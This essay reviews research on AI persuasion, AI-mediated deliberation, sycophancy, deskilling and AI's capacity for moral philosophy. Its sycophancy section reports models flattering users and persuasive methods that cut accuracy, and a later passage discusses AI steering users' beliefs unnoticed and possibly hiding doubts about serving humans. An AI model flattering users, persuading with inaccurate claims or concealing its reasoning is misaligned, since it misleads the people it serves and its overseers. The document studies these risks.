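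People who want votes or sales have a reason to avoid such a standard. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded best when they included many factual claims in their replies, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The experiments measured opinions soon after conversations that people were paid to have, so they probably overstate how much a campaign could persuade voters who are free to leave the conversation.

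In 2024, Finnveden cited a Google DeepMind test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. The later, larger experiments suggest that this advantage depends on what the people running the model ask it to do.

### When a group agrees

AI can also mediate between people without taking a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the top statements. The participants then rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes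 a revised set.

In 75 groups, one member competed with the machine as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed widened by about eight percentage points, so groups ended up less divided. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement had won, so good mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

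The team then repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. These participants didn't have the expert testimony or fact-finding phase that are normal in a citizens' assembly.

Agreement is evidence of truth when people reach it independently, which is why Shulman wanted rival teams to train their models separately. Mediation removes that independence. If four members of a group have read the same false crime statistic, a statement that represents them well will include it, and the fifth member may move towards believing it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Their experiments are evidence that AI can help people find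 a position they can all accept, which is valuable in politics, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider adding an AI expert that participants could question, or notes like those on X. They also warn that a system that seeks approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them. As a remedy, they suggest mediating between small groups first and then between groups of groups, so that people can inspect each stage.

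Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's point that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim for it. Other people may refuse to take part, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. A more modest use of AI avoids part of this problem. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but nobody's policy views changed.

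### What people want from an adviser

All of these tools are designed for people who want to know the truth. Oliver Sourbut, who helped run a workshop behind an article by Forethought, suggests in a comment on the article that people's motivation may be most of the problem. People often repeat and believe things to maintain their alliances, especially when they feel threatened or when the truth is hard to find. A propagandist can exploit this by spreading convincing fakes until people conclude, correctly, that they can't tell what is real and fall back on loyalty to their own side.

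Experiments on sycophancy (the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users) support part of this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Participants in the 2026 conspiracy experiments also rated the AI more highly when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Both findings count against MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that users in an open market will prefer honest models.

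The results from X are more encouraging, because raters there favoured neutral notes with good sources. But those raters are volunteers assessing other people's posts, and the algorithm favours notes that please both sides. People may well value accuracy more when judging a public correction than when asking about their own quarrels. If so, an adviser rated by a whole community could stay more honest than one each user picks privately.

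Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, though other changes over that time may have contributed to the drop. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Neither team tested how well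 people judge claims, but the Turkish result suggests that the loss of skill depends on how the AI is designed.

### Propagandists and early leads

The same abilities are useful to people who want to deceive. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks AI is roughly as persuasive as a human in many contexts, and worries mainly that a few powerful actors could dominate public argument. Forethought adds that if most people learn about the world through AI systems, whoever controls those systems can influence millions of people at once. Better forecasts and analysis could also help a group that is already ahead gain more money or power, and then buy still better tools.

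One reply is Finnveden's view that most catastrophic risk comes from mistakes, which better information would prevent. If he is right, giving everyone better tools does more good than harm even though some people misuse them. But nobody has counted how many harmful decisions are mistakes. The reply also doesn't cover people who seize power deliberately, since good advice would make them more effective.

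Another reply is that wide access stops any one group from getting far ahead. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at a similar time, so that they can check one another. The corrective conversations in the 2026 conspiracy experiments give this some support, because a second AI system was able to repair what the first had done, if people agreed to talk to it. But on X, where anyone can apply to run an AI writer and Miller and colleagues count 32 accounts that went on to publish notes, the company's own writer supplies more than half of the notes readers see. The main limit on its influence is that people still rate the notes.

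Open auditing has the best evidence, at least as a way for researchers to compare tools. Li and Bakker could discover that late submission was hiding the quality of their notes only because X publishes the ratings and the scoring algorithm. Forethought hopes that such audits will prevent trust lock-in by exposing tools that don't deserve their users' trust. This works only if users act on the findings. None of these studies tested whether they would, and the experiments on flattery suggest that many would stay with the tool they like.

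Forethought argues for releasing tools early, even if they are imperfect, because some tool will get the early lead anyway, and careful builders who wait may leave it to careless ones. It also expects careful builders to lose an advantage as AI takes over development. A good misinformation tracker now requires editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of, but later it may mostly require computing power, which propagandists can also buy. This is a reasonable case for starting early, as long as careful builders can tell whether their own tool deserves people's trust, which is hardest when they have no ground truth to test it against.

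## Using AI for moral reflection before decisions become permanent

Two governments could agree on every fact about a new kind of digital mind and still disagree about whether a company may own it, because the question is partly about values. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early rules about their rights could affect most of the beings who ever live. Questions like this call for moral reflection, which means examining and possibly revising one's values in light of arguments, evidence and experience.

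MacAskill's essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series whose central argument he developed with Moorhouse. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value people could, and that a single moral error could make even a rich, peaceful and free society miss out on most of that value. Much past moral progress came from groups who protested on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't protest, and a company could design digital workers never to complain.

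In one model, the value of the future is the product of people's scores on several independent challenges. With ten challenges and a score of 80 per cent on each, the future reaches 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of its potential. Nine perfect scores and one score of 10 per cent give 10 per cent. If the scores were averaged instead, the same two futures would reach 80 and 91 per cent, and one moral error would cause only a modest loss.

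An error does lasting damage only if nobody corrects it. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values controls the future and can no longer be revised. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could enforce a law or a treaty indefinitely. Habit could have a similar effect, since people who profit from owning AI systems won't want to give them up. He also worries that the first country or company to seize resources in space could keep them for good.

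### Buying time

One response is to settle the hard philosophical questions first. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai describes a "long reflection", in which humanity halts technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, then spends thousands or even millions of years on philosophy. In the comments he guesses that it would take at least a century.

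The economist Robin Hanson objects that many small choices add up over decades to changes that are hard to reverse, so preventing lasting change would take a world government with power over almost everything. Such a government could itself become impossible to remove.

The best reply is to postpone only a few decisions. MacAskill suggests delaying some, such as who owns other star systems, and writing expiry dates into new laws and institutions. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This plan needs far less control than a general halt, though somebody would still have to restrain whoever wanted to settle space first. MacAskill thinks the world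 probably won't agree to wait.

### How AI could help people reflect

If people have little time to reflect before decisions become permanent, AI could help them use that time better. Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good AI forecaster could bring their views closer. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would acknowledge once someone pointed them out.

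AI could also explore what conclusions a person's values lead to. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought, with different starting points and methods. If most of the simulations reached the same conclusion, the person would have some reason to trust it. If the conclusions varied widely, the person would at least learn that the answer depends on the starting point.

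For the nearer term, MacAskill recommends building and spreading tools for deliberation, including AI "coaches" for big life decisions and AI help with diplomacy. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He also wants AI advisers to have some moral character and push back when a user's aims are narrow or selfish, as a good human adviser would. He wants donors to buy early access to the best models and pay for the computing power to research big strategic and philosophical questions, because he doubts that anyone else will pay for enough of it.

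### Why people might still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all this help would bring people to the same values. The agreement they have in mind would require most people with power to reach the correct view of what makes a future good and then act on it.

Present agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after more moral reflection. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any goal. Once people have plenty of both, someone who cares only about pleasure may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences may think that life nearly worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their views could grow as they do more, just as two walkers heading in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100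 miles.

The first of two branches of the main argument in *Convergence and Compromise* assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. People with superintelligent advisers may well discover these facts, but the truth could be so far from what people want that they don't act on it. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning the claims that would require the greatest sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

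Now suppose there are no such facts, and the right values for a person are the ones they would hold after ideal reflection. The gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but people have less reason to converge on the same values. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also need to reflect in compatible ways, for example by giving similar weight to intuitions that conflict with a simple theory. Shared human nature is too vague to settle all these questions.

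Both branches assume a narrow target, meaning that few futures are nearly as good as the best one. If many are, people can disagree about the details without losing much. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post asked whether it might be fairly easy to solve philosophy well enough for a pretty good future. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it.

People may also not want to act on the conclusions they would reach after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of thought, you might conclude that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, but few people would take back the present because of that. Others will accept only reflection that leaves their religion or politics intact, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Explaining the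 arguments may not help either if people lack the abilities needed to follow them, as with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most want only so much for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would earn them $800 billion a year without touching the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

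### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a minority that finds the right view and trades with everyone else. If most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, they could have the whole Milky Way while a small group that wants to create as much wellbeing as possible takes the other galaxies, and each side would get almost everything it wants. Some goods can also satisfy two views at once, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society that has both.

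Trade works badly between groups that always want more resources and want to use them in incompatible ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where people with the right moral view are one of these groups. They roughly guess that if one person in a thousand held suitable altruistic values, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those who always want more. Without gains from trade, these altruists would then control about 1 per cent of that larger group's resources.

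Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If even a few threats were carried out, they could destroy much of the future's value, according to views that give suffering extra weight. And if only a handful of people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right moral view.

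MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from under 1 per cent in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after considering that people might aim at the good and trade for it, then lowered it slightly after further analysis. He did not calculate these numbers, but the increase is informative because he became more hopeful while still doubting that most people would agree.

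If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about convergence, reflection is still worth supporting, but for different reasons. It could enlarge the minority that trade depends on and show people what they can give up with little loss. Their view also strengthens the case for spreading power widely and making early agreements temporary, so that minority views last long enough for the people who hold them to bargain.

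MacAskill and Moorhouse would act mostly as if convergence were possible, because they think effort could achieve more in that case. If nobody's values converge, a person can improve the future by their own standards mainly by gaining power. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold might gain about a millionth of the value they would get from total control. Suppose instead that convergence is broad, and that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of what is possible. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also a millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a career spent on these problems could do better than that. The comparison is not evidence that convergence is likely.

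### Philosophy without a proof checker

AI can enlarge that minority only if it reasons well about ethics, and it is hard to tell whether it does. A computer can't check an argument that digital minds deserve the vote the way it can check a mathematical proof. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. Anyone can run the checker without trusting OpenAI or following the proof.

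In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which ends with a proof, a philosophical dispute can always continue with another objection. He compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer at any time, so even if it eventually settled on the right one, an observer could never tell that it had.

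Wei Dai breaks philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and the ones they have considered change how they propose and evaluate others in future. A model might learn to imitate the evaluations, but it would have few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and changes in how philosophers think leave little trace in the training data. Developers could search for the arguments that a model of human judgement rates most highly, but they might find arguments that exploit the model's weaknesses. Wei Dai would prefer to understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, so that AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but nobody knows how to do this yet.

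His later post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators did badly long after they had mastered landscapes. Good training examples are scarce in both cases. With hands, though, anyone can spot a sixth finger, and photographers can take more pictures. Philosophy has no equally easy way to check answers or produce more good examples.

A commenter objected that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't trust it with important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Wei Dai replied that technology could still advance faster than people's wisdom, and that some groups might lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. The objection also assumes that people can spot bad philosophy, which they may be unable to do when the AI is persuasive.

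One danger is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users' thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Someone who discusses the ownership of digital minds with a flattering AI adviser could find each step reasonable and still end up with whatever conclusion suits them. Forethought proposes, among other remedies, an independent agency that rates models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. It would test whether models give sound reasons, recognise when they are making up an explanation, and avoid statements that are true but misleading. Forethought also wants people to collect high-quality data on how to judge conceptual arguments. The agency's tests could catch a lot of bad advice, but they can't establish that a model's moral conclusions are right.

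MacAskill also suggests that, when shaping an AI's motives, developers could aim for good methods of moral reasoning instead of a fixed set of values, because an AI with a slightly wrong method may correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly wrong values will tend to keep them. He doubts that companies will do this, since they want predictable and uncontroversial answers, and an AI that revises its values is harder to keep under human control. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a competent philosopher should be unsure whether serving humans is always right, so training an AI to be certain of it could distort its thinking about ethics or teach it to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested having one system do philosophy and others simply follow instructions.

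### Reasons for optimism

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) estimates a 60 per cent or so chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago. He also argues that because evolution didn't select people for philosophy, developers who deliberately aim for it should be able to do better.

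He describes two ways to try. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best systems grade the next generation. This works as long as judges can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. But errors could build up. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of rewarding persuasion over insight, the chance of avoiding this in all ten rounds is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein for Forethought, was also sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

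In the other plan, from Shulman, developers would train several AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust the systems that use those rules on philosophy. This resembles Finnveden's idea of using short-term forecasts to learn how to make long-term ones. Shulman's plan would eliminate rules that fail in science or forecasting. But two systems could do equally well in those fields and still reach different conclusions about ethics if their rules differ only in which moral intuitions to trust.

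Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that much of this can wait. In his view, people need to take the next few steps well but don't have to know the whole path. AI systems don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is wrong, and on many harder questions they can ask people. He expects advanced AI to become capable of philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether it will be inclined to reason in ways people would endorse. He makes an exception for manipulation, because it is hard to say exactly where honest persuasion ends, and people will need AI to respect that boundary while they are still using it to work out other questions.

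### First attempts and tests

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes for proposals on automating the kind of thinking that helps people act wisely. The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000. He argued that much wisdom consists of lessons stored from experience rather than solutions worked out on the spot, and that these lessons lose some of their value when the world changes quickly. One judge, the philosopher David Manley, replied that following inherited practices is wise only when someone has checked that they still apply. Thane Ruthenis, who came second, described philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately. The judges found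 this stimulating but thought it covered only a fraction of philosophy. Chris Leong compared ways of training wise AI, including imitation of wise people, and Gabriel Recchia proposed building datasets for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements.

One judge noted that Recchia's basic idea wasn't very original, but that people could start on it without large resources or access to unreleased models. Another entry, by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, proposed improving how language models combine information from different contexts. The judge Linh Chi Nguyen feared that success would advance dangerous abilities too much to be justified by the help to philosophy. So in philosophy, as elsewhere, work on helpful AI can also speed up dangerous AI.

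Tests of AI models' current ability are still crude. Bentham's Bulldog rates them as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, though this is his impression rather than the result of an experiment. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. The study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, so a persuasive but mistaken adviser would also score well.

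*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) shows a way to detect faults in moral advice without knowing the right answers. If an adviser's verdict on a moral question changes with the wording, it has made a mistake on at least one version, whichever moral theory is true. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 people representative of the American population. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second experiment with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so the models' advice could reverse when the question was reworded. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning suggested that both biases came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which gives some support to the worry that such training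 can distort moral reasoning. The models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the same test can be used on them.
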